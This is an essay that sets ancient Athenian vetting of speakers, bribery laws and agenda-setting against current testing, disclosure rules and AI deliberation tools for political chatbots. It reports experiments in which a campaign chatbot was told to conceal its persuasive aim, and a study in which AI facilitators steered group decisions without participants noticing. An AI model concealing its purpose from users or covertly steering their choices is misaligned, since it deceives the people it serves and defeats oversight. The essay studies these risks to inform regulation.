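Historians disagree about how complete Aeschines' list is. Dinarchus says in one of his speeches that speakers and generals had to own land in Attica, the territory of Athens, and have legitimate children. Many scholars think this rule did not apply to speakers, because Aeschines does not mention it and because the orator Andocides spoke in public while childless. Gagliardi, in *Athenian Dokimasiai*, replies that Andocides' case proves little, since a disqualified man could go on speaking, as Timarchus did, until somebody challenged him. He thinks the rule may have been an old one that nobody had repealed. He also thinks an accuser could probably raise prostitution against a would-be official at his vetting, although it was not among the set questions.

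Scholars disagree about why prostitution disqualified a speaker. One influential view is that Athenians despised a man who let another man penetrate him, because he had given up the dominant role they expected of a citizen. Fisher thinks the legal issue was payment. Aeschines never says exactly which acts Timarchus performed, which would be odd if the case depended on them. Some scholars see the whole procedure as a way for elite rivals to attack each other, with sex as little more than a pretext. Fisher disagrees, because ordinary jurors seem to have taken the moral charges seriously. Aeschines had a tactical reason to bring this case, but the jurors could still have convicted Timarchus for moral reasons.

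### Whom to vet, and for what

Vetting everyone singles nobody out, but it easily becomes a formality. Athens had some 1,200 officials a year, yet Todd's survey names only three would-be officials who failed. Most rejections, however, must have gone unrecorded. Vetting every speaker would also have been dangerous, because whoever ran it could have decided which advice the Assembly heard.

Vetting advisers only when someone challenges them keeps the platform open and requires no work when nobody objects. Aeschines defended this approach at the start of his speech against Timarchus, saying that "private enmities do very often correct public affairs". They can, but enemies choose whom to challenge and when. Timarchus spoke for years before Aeschines, whom he was prosecuting, challenged him and had him stripped of his rights. A worse adviser with fewer enemies might never have faced a court.

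Those who vet advisers must also decide what to examine. Character is the easiest to attack without evidence, because almost any rumour seems relevant. Competence matters more, but someone has to set the standard, and in Athens that would probably have meant educated men deciding which of their fellow citizens were fit to speak. A competent adviser can also be dishonest. Past conduct is easier to check, since witnesses can say whether a man served on a campaign. But examining it can become a way to settle old scores, as it did after the civil war, and it doesn't help in judging a newcomer.

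### Testing AI systems before release

An AI developer can test a system before anyone uses it, and can put the same questions to every new model. Such testing resembles the scrutiny of officials more than the challenge Timarchus faced, except that the developer usually sets the questions and marks the answers.

Governments have mostly tested AI models for other dangers. In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, hacking and software development but not political persuasion. Britain's AI Security Institute has since helped to run the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but these are research on what makes models persuasive, and no model had to pass them before its release.

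Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they will test for, and they differ on whether to include persuasion. OpenAI included it in its first framework in December 2023. When it tested GPT-4o the following year, it compared the model's political articles and conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely instead on its rules for users, which include limits on political campaigning, and on investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to the abilities it tracks in September 2025.

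The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed it. Persuasion therefore remains part of safety testing, but the code and Google DeepMind's framework both target severe, large-scale harm, and a bot that swings a local referendum might never reach that threshold.

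OpenAI and Anthropic also test models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. OpenAI found that bias was most likely to appear when the question was emotionally charged. The next month Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as to write one essay for a policy and another against it. A second model then judges whether the first helped both sides equally well.

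A model that argues equally well for both sides can score perfectly on Anthropic's test and still be very persuasive for whichever campaign uses it. Bias tests are therefore more informative about general assistants than about campaigns' persuasion bots. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which gives the government of the day some say in that decision.

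### The EU's rules for systems that influence voting

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal scrutiny of political AI. Annex III classes some uses as high-risk, including influencing the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics, are exempt. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, developers must assess its risks, document how it works, and make sure that it keeps logs and that people can oversee it.

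These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France is due to elect a president in the spring of 2027, before the duties take effect. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Campaign bots are likely to change often, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

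The category has two other limits. First, it depends on a system's intended use, so it would cover a bot built to win votes but not a general assistant that happens to sway its users. But a campaign that turns a general assistant into a persuasion bot can take on the developer's duties. Second, developers of systems in the category may assess their own compliance without an outside examiner, whereas an Athenian archon had to answer to people who might vote against him.

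### What a test before release can predict

Testing a model before release can show how persuasive it is under particular instructions, how many of its claims are false, and whether it treats opposing requests alike. These results are useful for comparing models but much less useful for predicting what a model will do once a campaign has it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that new instructions or further training could make the same model more persuasive. Anyone who downloads an open model can make these changes after its developer has finished testing. In the same experiments, versions of a single model differed in persuasiveness, so a test result for one may not hold for the next. Tests that measure only changes in opinion can also miss a system that is good at getting existing supporters to act.

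The hidden campaign that Velez and colleagues ran depended on instructions added to an ordinary assistant, so testing the underlying model would not have revealed it. An examiner would have needed to test the finished product with those instructions in place.

A laboratory test also cannot predict how many voters a system will reach, which may matter more to an election than how persuasive the system is.

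Some of these problems have practical remedies. Developers could repeat their tests whenever a model changes, and regulators could require campaigns to submit the system that voters will actually use. Testers could also borrow the Athenian scrutiny's open question by inviting outsiders to bring evidence against a system before its release. Timarchus's trial suggests that accusers should have to produce a conversation others can repeat, since rumours about a model's politics are no better evidence than the rumours about his youth.

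## Making advisers reveal whose interest they serve

Scrutiny dealt with how a man had lived, so the Assembly could not learn from it whether somebody was paying him for the speech he was about to make. No known Athenian rule required speakers to declare who paid them. Instead, the city threatened those who secretly served somebody else, first with a curse and then with several laws, and relied on other citizens to catch them.

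### The curse and the laws

A herald opened each meeting of the Assembly and the Council with a prayer that cursed the city's enemies. Its wording survives only in a parody by Aristophanes. Conover, in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, thinks the curse covered a long list of offences, including taking a bribe and then speaking against the people's interests. Demosthenes once had the curse read out in court against a man he accused of lying to the Assembly.

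A curse needs no evidence, because it leaves the gods to find out what a man has done and why. *Curses and Social Control in the Law Courts of Classical Athens* argues that the most frightening oaths in homicide trials came where people doubted that ordinary penalties could control perjury. The Athenians may have had the same doubt about speakers. But in 479, with a Persian army in their territory, they punished a speaker themselves. A councillor named Lycides proposed listening to a Persian messenger, and his fellow citizens stoned him and his family. The historian Herodotus, who tells the story, did not know whether Lycides had taken Persian money or simply liked the proposal.

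Citizens could also prosecute advisers who deceived them. Under one law, anyone who deceived the people by a promise could be impeached and put to death. Kremmydas (2013), in *The Discourse of Deception and Characterization in Attic Oratory*, counts only two known prosecutions for deceiving the people, both in the fifth century. One was the trial of Miltiades, described below. The other was against the men who had persuaded the Assembly to execute several of its own generals in 406, a decision it later regretted. Speakers in the fourth century still accused each other of deceiving the people, but in trials on other charges.

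The law on bribed speakers survives because Hypereides quoted it when he defended Euxenippus, the man who reported his dream to the Assembly. It had clauses on overthrowing the democracy and betraying cities or ships, followed by one on any *rhetor* who "does not say what is best for the Athenian people, taking money". Carawan (1987), in *Eisangelia and Euthyna*, thinks the Athenians added this last clause around 411 or soon after, and had previously dealt with corruption and deception in separate laws. The penalty was death or a fine of ten times the bribe. Hypereides thought it right that only speakers faced this risk, since they enjoyed the honours and profits of speaking.

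Under this wording a prosecutor had to show both that the speaker had taken money and that his advice was bad. The clause did not cover sincere bad advice or, apparently, good advice that somebody had paid for. Conover points out that the Athenians had no separate word for a bribe. They called it a gift, and a more general law punished gifts given or received "to the harm of the people".

Demosthenes, by contrast, told the jury in *On the False Embassy*, his speech against Aeschines, that the lawgiver had banned such rewards outright because the city could no longer trust the policy judgment of a man who took them. As the prosecutor, he had good reason to read the law strictly, but he identified a real problem with waiting for harm before acting. An adviser in someone's pay may be right today, but listeners who rely on his judgment will still be relying on it when his paymaster's interests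 differ from theirs.

### Miltiades and the promise of gold

Miltiades was already well known in Athens, and the victory over the Persians at Marathon in 490 made him more so. Soon afterwards, Herodotus writes, he asked the Athenians for seventy ships, an army and money. He would not name the target. He said only that he would take them to a country where they could easily carry off plenty of gold, and they agreed.

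Miltiades sailed to the island of Paros, on the pretext that the Parians had sent warships to Marathon with the Persian fleet. Herodotus adds that he had a private grudge, because a Parian had slandered him to a Persian called Hydarnes. Miltiades besieged the city and demanded a hundred talents, a huge sum, to leave. The Parians refused, and doubled the height of the weakest part of their wall at night. Miltiades returned without the gold, and his thigh was infected.

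Xanthippus, the father of Pericles, prosecuted Miltiades for deceiving the Athenians and called for the death penalty. Miltiades was too ill to speak, so he lay on a couch before the court while his friends defended him by recalling the battle of Marathon and his capture of the island of Lemnos for Athens. According to Herodotus, the people spared his life but fined him fifty talents. He died of gangrene, and his son Cimon paid the fine.

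Historians disagree about who tried him. Hansen treats the case as an impeachment before the Assembly. Carawan thinks the Assembly heard a preliminary complaint and proposed the penalty, and that the Areopagus, a council of former archons, gave the final verdict.

It is not obvious what Miltiades lied about. The Athenians knew when they voted that he was keeping the destination secret. He may well have hidden a grudge, but Herodotus wrote decades later and could hardly have known how much it mattered. Paros was also a rich island, which might have tempted a commander with no grudge. The only claim anyone could check was his promise of gold, which proved false because the siege failed. Xanthippus would probably have lost the same case if Miltiades had come home with the money.

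### Demosthenes against Aeschines

The trial of Aeschines better shows how a prosecutor tried to prove a motive, because both sides' speeches survive. Aeschines and Demosthenes had both served as envoys to Philip in 346, when Athens made peace with him. According to Demosthenes, Aeschines told the Assembly on his return that Philip would spare the Phocians, who were allies of Athens, and restrain their enemy Thebes. Philip then crushed the Phocians and left Thebes stronger. Demosthenes brought his charges at the audit Aeschines had to undergo as an envoy. The trial of Timarchus delayed the case, which reached court in 343.

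Demosthenes admitted that an envoy could be wrong without being corrupt. He asked the jurors to forgive Aeschines if he had been stupid and to execute him if he had been paid. He then argued that stupidity did not fit the facts. If Aeschines had believed his own report, either Philip had made him explicit promises or Philip's charm had led him to expect too much. Philip would then have made a fool of him and ruined his reputation, so Aeschines should have hated Philip more than anyone else in Athens did, but nobody had ever heard him complain about Philip.

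Aeschines was also the only Athenian to speak for the envoys who asked Athens to support Philip's membership of the league of Greek peoples that looked after the sanctuary at Delphi. Demosthenes concluded that Aeschines must have sold himself before he made his report.

In Kremmydas's account, the jurors knew that politicians had often deceived them, so Aeschines briefly looked like another victim. Demosthenes then ruled out the possibility that Aeschines had been deceived, which separated him from the jurors and gave them a reason to be angry with him.

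The evidence against another envoy, Philocrates, was stronger. Demosthenes said that Philocrates had admitted in the Assembly to taking money, and that he was openly building houses, importing timber and exchanging gold with bankers. Demosthenes had no evidence this public against Aeschines, but he had once invited any envoy who disapproved of Philocrates to stand up in the Assembly and say so. Nobody did, and Demosthenes cited Aeschines' silence as further proof against him.

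But an honest man who had been deceived might also have kept quiet. Demosthenes said that ignorance was no excuse for a man who had volunteered for politics, so admitting he had been deceived could have ended Aeschines' career. Aeschines may also have still believed that Athens was better off at peace with Philip. Demosthenes had argued similarly in 346, when his speech *On the Peace* urged the Athenians not to risk a war over Philip's place in the league. In his defence, Aeschines maintained that he had only reported what he heard and had promised nothing.

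The report that Aeschines was acquitted by thirty votes comes from a later writer, Idomeneus. Plutarch's *Life of Demosthenes* casts doubt on whether the case came to trial, but modern historians generally accept that it did. If the figure is right, nearly half the jurors voted to convict Aeschines on a case that depended heavily on how he had behaved afterwards.

### Judging motives by results

Athenian jurors could not question Philip's treasurer or search an envoy's accounts in Macedon, so when a siege failed or an ally fell, they were tempted to infer that someone had taken a bribe. One court convicted the general Timotheus of taking bribes because he had failed to help a fellow commander, and fined him a hundred talents. Conover estimates that this was nearly 70% of the city's annual income.

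Conviction seems to have been common once a case came to a vote. In the bribery impeachments whose outcome and penalty Conover could establish, eight men were sentenced to death, Timotheus was fined, and Aeschines was acquitted. Four of the eight were envoys in a single case. Demosthenes describes Aeschines' trial as part of the usual audit, so it may not count as an impeachment. Sensational convictions were also the most likely to leave a record.

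In *Lessons from Athenians' Efforts to Define Corruption* (2021), Conover sees some sense in judging by results. He argues that several trials a year let large juries debate what an envoy or a general owed the city, and that this strengthened the democracy, but he does not think the trials made bribery rarer.

But the method had serious flaws. It punished honest advisers for bad luck, and a speaker who took money for his advice had little to fear if it turned out well. Accusations of bribery were also so common that they are hard to use as evidence. *On Bribing Athenian Ambassadors* (Perlman 1976) remarks that a reader of Greek comedy and oratory would think bribery was the main force in relations between cities, and notes that some scholars warn against taking the charges at face value.

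Citizens also could not reliably spot a liar by listening to him. In a speech of 330 BC that Kremmydas analyses, Aeschines said that ordinary liars stay vague because they fear being caught. He complained that Demosthenes instead swore oaths, gave dates for events he knew would never happen and named people he had never seen, so that he sounded exactly like an honest man. Aeschines was not a neutral witness, but modern listeners have the same difficulty. The chatbots in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also persuaded people with many specific claims, and participants hardly noticed when many of them were false.

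### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Jurors could not have read any agreement between Philip and Aeschines, but a campaign's instructions to its chatbot exist in writing, so voters could see them before the conversation starts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effects of this disclosure.

They recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, chatted with an AI for between two and six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers introduced the chatbot as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal. The same chatbot talked to everybody, and only the disclosure on the screen differed:

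| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 509 people | No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| 494 people | A card and banners marking the chat as AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| 497 people | The same label, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points |

The third group received a card stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and naming the position it would argue for. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions not to reveal this. Throughout the chat, they saw the banners repeating that the AI was trying to change their opinion.

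The label alone made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the chatbot's purpose cut the shift by almost seven points, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so the figures in the table are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group. The differences between the groups are therefore more reliable than the 6.3-point shift that remained.

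People who knew the chatbot's purpose looked harder for flaws and silently argued back more. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who were not told, so the smaller effect did not come from people giving up early.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

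That cannot be the whole explanation, because labels also fail to reduce persuasion when readers are unsure who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Of the readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

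The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers, however, responded less well to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

Gallegos and colleagues ran their study in July 2024, so attitudes to AI may have changed since, and they chose policies on which few people had firm views. Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument made it little less persuasive, but people resisted when they knew somebody had set the machine to change their minds.

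### What the law requires

A European rule on identity took effect just after this experiment. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. It was obvious to nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and knowing it did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. A regulator therefore need not prove what the deployer intended. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A campaign bot that hides its purpose but makes mostly accurate claims might well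 fall outside the ban. Like the Athenian clause on bribed speakers, the ban requires somebody to show harm, and voters will disagree about whether a particular election result was harmful.

The EU's political advertising rules come closer to revealing whose interest an adviser serves. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose who would see an advertisement, it must also explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots but recommend its approach as a model. One unwelcome side effect is that Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU because they considered the rules unworkable, which gives campaigns a reason to look for other ways of reaching voters.

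American rules vary by state. Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to the AI agents that campaigns used to text voters in 2026.

More than half the states also have laws on AI-made or deceptive election material, mainly images, audio and video. Since January 2025, for example, California has required political committees to label certain advertisements they produced or substantially altered with AI. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a separate California law against deceptive AI election content for violating freedom of speech. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required AI labels nationwide, but neither passed.

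None of these laws requires a campaign to tell voters what it has instructed its chatbot to do. Such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States, although U.S. courts have generally allowed laws that require political advertisers to name their sponsors.

### The limits of disclosure

Participants in the British experiment had to keep the warning card on the screen for at least ten seconds before the conversation began, and they had only one conversation with the warning on display. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the warning might lose some of its force as people get used to it. A citizen who attended every Assembly meeting heard the herald's curse forty times a year, and may have largely stopped noticing it.

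A campaign could also mislead voters through the disclosure it writes. It could publish a harmless set of instructions and run its chatbot on a different set. Or it could train its slant into the chatbot, so that even the real instructions would look harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor would have an advantage over an Athenian jury, because the instructions and the conversations can be stored and compared with what voters saw.

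Disclosure does not separate good advice from bad, either. The warning made people more resistant to the chatbot's case in general, but the experiment did not measure whether they became better at telling its true claims from false ones. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, a speaker complains that the city loses good advice whenever it suspects the adviser of corruption. Disclosure could similarly make a health department's chatbot much less effective at encouraging vaccination.

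Disclosure also hurts a campaign's reputation. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But those instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's goal from them. An honest campaign would not need that order, and people might judge it less harshly. The researchers tested the disclosure only as a whole, so nobody yet knows how much of the reaction came from learning about the persuasion and how much from learning about the concealment.

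Even a small penalty for disclosure gives campaigns a reason to avoid it. In this experiment, a campaign that disclosed everything would have lost half its effect and some goodwill, while one that disclosed only its use of AI would have lost nothing. A voluntary code would therefore mostly hurt the campaigns that followed it.

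## Controlling who frames the question

Even voters who know exactly whom an adviser serves can vote only on the question put to them. In the early 340s a councillor named Apollodorus persuaded the Council to ask the Assembly whether surplus revenue should go to the army or to the festival fund, which paid for citizens to attend the city's festivals. That wording could affect the result without anyone lying, because it offered only two choices, and a citizen who wanted to split the money had to stand up and say so.

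### The path of an Athenian proposal

The Council put a question to the Assembly in a preliminary decree, which a herald read out before the debate. A closed preliminary decree contained a complete draft, while an open one left the decision to the Assembly. According to *Athenian Democracy on Paper* (Aldrup-MacDonald, 2018), perhaps half of the surviving decrees contain phrases showing that the Assembly passed the Council's text more or less unchanged.

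Historians disagree about what citizens could propose from the floor of the Assembly. On one view, a citizen had to submit every proposal to the Council first, and could put it to the Assembly himself if the Council preferred another draft. Aldrup-MacDonald thinks citizens could also write new proposals during the meeting. Hegesippus, for instance, told the Assembly that he had written a decree during the meeting at which Philip's envoys spoke. Another citizen, Telemachus, got the Assembly to order the Council to bring forward honours for a man called Heraclides. Requiring Telemachus to go through the Council first would have been absurd, since he was asking the Assembly to tell the Council what to consider. If Aldrup-MacDonald is right, the Council could frame a question first but could not stop the Assembly from raising another.

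Citizens could also amend a draft, using the formula "everything else as the Council proposed, but". In 418/17 Adosius proposed in the Council that the city fence a sacred precinct, pay for the fence out of the precinct's income, and fine the responsible officials 1,000 drachmas if they missed the deadline. He then amended his own proposal in the Assembly, making the tenant pay for the fence and raising the fine to 10,000 drachmas. The secretary recorded both versions, so anyone who read the inscription could see what had changed between the Council and the Assembly.

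The decree also named its mover, and another citizen could later prosecute him for it. Aldrup-MacDonald argues that the mover handed in a written draft and the Council's secretary added little more than a heading, so the words the Athenians voted on were usually a politician's own. Many scholars have assumed instead that the secretary composed the final text from his minutes, but Aldrup-MacDonald finds no evidence that the secretary kept minutes.

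### Lot and rotation

A politician who wanted to control the agenda had to deal with officials who kept changing. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the fifty councillors on duty drew lots for a chairman, who served for one night and one day and could never serve again. He kept the state seal and the keys to the temples that held the city's money and records. The council had 500 members and an ordinary year had about 355 days, so about seven in ten councillors must have held the post.

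In the fifth century the fifty on duty also presided over the Assembly. Later, on the day of a meeting, their chairman drew lots to choose a committee of nine, one from each of the other tribes, to preside instead. He then drew lots again to choose which of the nine would chair it. The committee received the agenda, put proposals to the vote and judged the show of hands.

These powers were the most useful ones for anyone trying to rig a meeting, and nobody knew until that day who would hold them. Bribing a chairman was of no use beyond that day, because someone else presided at the next meeting. Five weeks later another tribe's councillors were on duty, and within a year the whole Council had changed. The disadvantage was that men with little experience of presiding had to manage a large crowd and practised speakers, and in 406 an angry Assembly overrode the committee's objections to an unlawful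 vote.

### How practised speakers got round it

Athens chose its Council by lottery from volunteers, so a leading politician could enter. Demosthenes was a councillor in the year Athens made peace with Philip. Aeschines later alleged that Demosthenes had bought his seat and that other men had got onto the presiding committee by trickery. Aeschines was attacking an enemy in court, but he evidently expected jurors to believe that someone could fix a lottery.

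A speaker could also influence a decision through the timetable. Demosthenes proposed that the Assembly consider the peace over two meetings, with speeches at the first and only voting at the second. A citizen who thought of an objection overnight would have had no lawful chance to raise it. According to a witness for Aeschines, Demosthenes had a proposal written out in his own name at the second meeting, with the same terms as Philocrates' motion, and asked his neighbour whether he should hand it in.

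The name on a decree did not always identify its author. Plutarch reports that after Philip defeated Athens in 338, Demosthenes proposed decrees under his friends' names. Another speaker accused an opponent of having once put his name to other men's proposals, as sycophants did for money.

The way a decree was drafted could settle a dispute. In 335 Philip's son, Alexander the Great, demanded that Athens hand over Demosthenes and several other politicians. The Assembly seemed to have to choose between surrendering them and risking war. Demades then read out a decree that pleaded for the men but promised to punish them under Athenian law if they deserved it. The decree let the citizens refuse Alexander without openly defying him, and they passed it. The historian Diodorus calls it artfully written, and repeats a story that Demosthenes' friends had paid Demades five talents for his help.

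Citizens should have been able to correct a slanted draft by amending it, but only a little over a hundred surviving decrees include an amendment, and most of the amendments that can be compared with the original motion only add to it. Aldrup-MacDonald considers it possible that debate rarely changed a speaker's text. However, most surviving decrees confer honours, and few citizens would have bothered to amend those.

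### The Habermas Machine

An AI system that turns many people's comments into one statement has much of the Council's power over wording. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with such a system. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

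Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, but never spoke to one another. Each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predictions like votes in a ranked election. Members saw the leading drafts, ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then revised the statement, and members ranked the new versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

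To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, trained them, and offered them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's advantage was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the round of criticism.

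The process also changed opinions. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The drafted statement therefore seems to have increased agreement where reading fellow citizens' opinions did not, and whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on whether the statement is fair.

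The researchers looked for unfairness in the statements and their effects. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant tendency for groups to move further towards a position when their statements leaned further towards it. But all those groups used the same system, so this test could have missed a slant shared by all the system's statements.

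The participants also had no say over the questions, though they could criticise the answers the machine drafted. A language model generated candidate questions from examples, and the researchers vetted them.

### Later trials and criticisms

Ordinary chatbots may represent minority opinions less well than a system trained to summarise public views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the comments also affected the result. A city that pastes residents' comments into a general assistant should therefore not expect the balance that the Habermas Machine achieved.

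Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators in live discussions among 879 people, who met in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members discussed three charities for five minutes and then each proposed a split. One experiment gave every group three different companies' models as facilitators, in random order. The other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitation.

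The AI did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment, but it shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt more included. However, neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI had steered the result.

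The finding about steering came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, and five minutes is very short for a deliberation. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to judge these tools by whether users like them, because a group can feel that a discussion was fair without noticing that the facilitator influenced its decision.

Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A statement that everyone accepts may leave out the point they most need to argue about. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement that sets out their disagreement fairly. But in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that rewarding a system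 for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

### AI-drafted ballot initiatives

In a ballot initiative, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a law to a public vote. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that the need for legal expertise used to limit these proposals to well-organised groups, but that one person can now get a competent draft from a chatbot. Altman illustrates the danger with an imaginary 2029 campaign in which AI drafts a harsh immigration law, organises the signature drive and writes a different message for every voter.

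The argument about drafting is more convincing than the one about messages, since personalisation added so little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Easier drafting could also be good for democracy. An Athenian citizen who could not write a decree depended on someone who could, such as Demosthenes, and a chatbot would have given him an alternative.

The greater difficulty is that initiative voters can usually only accept or reject a fixed text. Altman proposes requiring a period of public debate after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. This would give opponents time to find a badly drafted or deceptive clause, but not a way to correct it. Switzerland goes further by letting parliament put a counter-proposal on the same ballot.

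### Is this deliberation at all?

In an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The classical key to the AI revolution*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that a machine which collects everyone's preferences and finds the most popular option would not be practising democracy. He draws on the historian Josiah Ober, who uses Athens as the model for a democracy in which citizens govern themselves directly. Tasioulas gives three reasons:

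- Democracy depends on citizens' considered judgments about the common good, which may differ from what each of them happens to want.
- Even if a machine could identify those judgments, people might not have formed them through informed debate with their equals.
- Citizens must make the decision themselves and be responsible for it.

This objection applies fully to some systems. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates deliberation to AI representatives because people using an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that AI groups agree more than the people they stand in for. Such delegates could mislead a council about what its residents would have concluded.

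The best reply is that AI can support deliberation and leave the judgment to people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, while public consultations attract thousands of comments but little discussion. They want AI to prompt people to reflect, summarise what they say and keep discussion civil. The system tested in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, helps people think through a policy before they meet, and tells those who ask for facts to look them up. Tasioulas accepts many such uses, including circulating alternative proposals and measuring how strongly people support each one.

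The Habermas Machine falls between these positions. People wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and chose among them, which is more than most citizens did on the Pnyx. But they did not debate with one another, and the machine did not inform them about the issue, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes in a sample public description of the system. The machine also chose which drafts to show them by predicting their votes. If it predicted someone's preferences wrongly, that person might never see the statement they would have chosen. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English.

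### Checks borrowed from Athens

An Athenian who disliked the Council's draft could support a rival one. A public body could offer participants a similar choice by commissioning statements from independent drafters, including different AI systems and a person. The 2024 comparison offers indirect support. Participants who saw both statements preferred the human's 44% of the time, and in those cases they would have missed the version they liked better if they had seen only the machine's. Several drafts from one model are a weaker safeguard, since they may all leave out the same thing. The Habermas Machine avoided exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make its drafts diverse.

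After participants have submitted their opinions, a lottery could decide which system drafts for which group, so that anyone who had tampered with one system would not know whom it would serve. Researchers in the charity experiment detected steering by comparing randomly ordered conditions, which shows that randomization can expose steering but not that a lottery reduces it. The Athenian lot chose among 500 men with different interests, whereas AI products from different firms may run on the same underlying model or have similar slants.

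**A public record of changes.** The inscription of Adosius's decree let readers compare the draft with the amendment. An AI tool could publish the original comments, every draft and the reason for each change. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. Residents could check whether their table's point was kept at each stage. This proposal still needs testing, although the paper cites an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. AI should not do the checking alone, because in the 2025 study of summaries, general-purpose models' ratings correlated poorly with people's (below 0.4).

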